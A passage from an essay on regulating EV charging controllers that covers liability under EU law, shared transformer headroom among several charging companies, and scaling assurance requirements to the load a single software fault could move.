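This division of responsibility is sensible, but it is not a legal rule, and contracts can change it. Suppose a meter reads 5 kW too low for a month and the transformer fails. The charging operator should have maintained the meter, but the software supplier might share the blame if its program never compared the reading with other data. It would be hard to establish what happened without logs of readings, commands and actual currents.

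The AI Act puts most duties on the supplier of a high-risk system, but an operator that buys an ordinary scheduling program and uses it as the only protection for a transformer may legally become the supplier of such a system. Under the amendments, the original supplier must then provide documentation and technical access and disclose known failure modes, unless it clearly stated beforehand that its product must not become a high-risk system. An operator should therefore check for such a statement before signing the contract.

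The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A resident whose house burns down because of defective charging software could claim against the software's maker without proving negligence. The network operator would have to claim for a damaged transformer under its contracts or national law, because the directive excludes property used only for professional purposes.

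A transformer can overload even when every charging company's program works correctly. Suppose three companies serve the same street. Each company's program reads 17 kW of headroom on the transformer and lets its own cars use all of it. Together the cars draw 51 kW, which puts the transformer 34 kW over its limit. Each company's proof is correct, but only under the assumption that nobody else is using the headroom. Someone has to divide the headroom among the companies, and the network operator is the natural choice because it is responsible for the whole transformer.

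### How much assurance to require

Delay harms the grid as well as the companies. Charging every car at full speed overloaded the transformer at the 42 kW site on most days. If strict rules keep better controllers away from such a site for two years, the overloading continues in the meantime. Energy Systems Catapult's *Response to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's consultation* argues that licensing should be proportionate to risk and should support innovation and competition. The British government also expects flexible demand to lower household bills, according to DESNZ's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems Programme (SSES) enduring governance government response*.

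This argument supports controlled charging in general more than neural controllers in particular, because an operator can already install Round-Robin with scaling. At the 42 kW site, it served drivers almost as well as the fully trained network, so drivers there would lose little by waiting for the network. Drivers would lose more at a site like the 600-port district, where the trained controller delivered clearly more energy than Round-Robin.

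The argument for strict rules is that many small controllers can together affect the whole power system. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as introduced in November 2025, would regulate companies that can control at least 300 MW, the load of about 43,000 home chargers at 7 kW each. *Large Load Controllers* (2026), a DESNZ consultation that ran from June to September, covers cybersecurity rules for these companies and says the government may designate some of them as operators of essential services.

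Suppose one supplier's software runs 10,000 sites like the 42 kW one, and a faulty update tells every charger to run at full power. With a car at every port, the chargers would draw 2,200 MW. The continental European grid keeps reserves for the sudden loss of 3,000 MW, so the error could use up most of them. If each site had scaling that the update couldn't change, the chargers would draw at most 420 MW.

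Independent limits at each site are quick to check, so they delay flexibility very little, and they greatly reduce the damage a shared fault can do. They do not prevent the opposite fault, in which an update switches off all the cars at once and the load suddenly drops. Preventing that requires random delays and updates that reach a few sites at a time.

The load that one fault can move is thus a better basis for strict requirements than the presence of a neural network. A single car park with a tested relay and scaling needs a short assurance case. A supplier whose software controls hundreds of megawatts needs outside audits, strict control of updates and regular exercises, even if that software is a simple timer. The Commission's draft guidelines fit this principle poorly, because under them the high-risk class depends on whether the organisation using the software is a designated critical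 entity. A supplier could serve hundreds of small operators, none of them designated, and its controllers would stay outside the high-risk class however much load they moved together.
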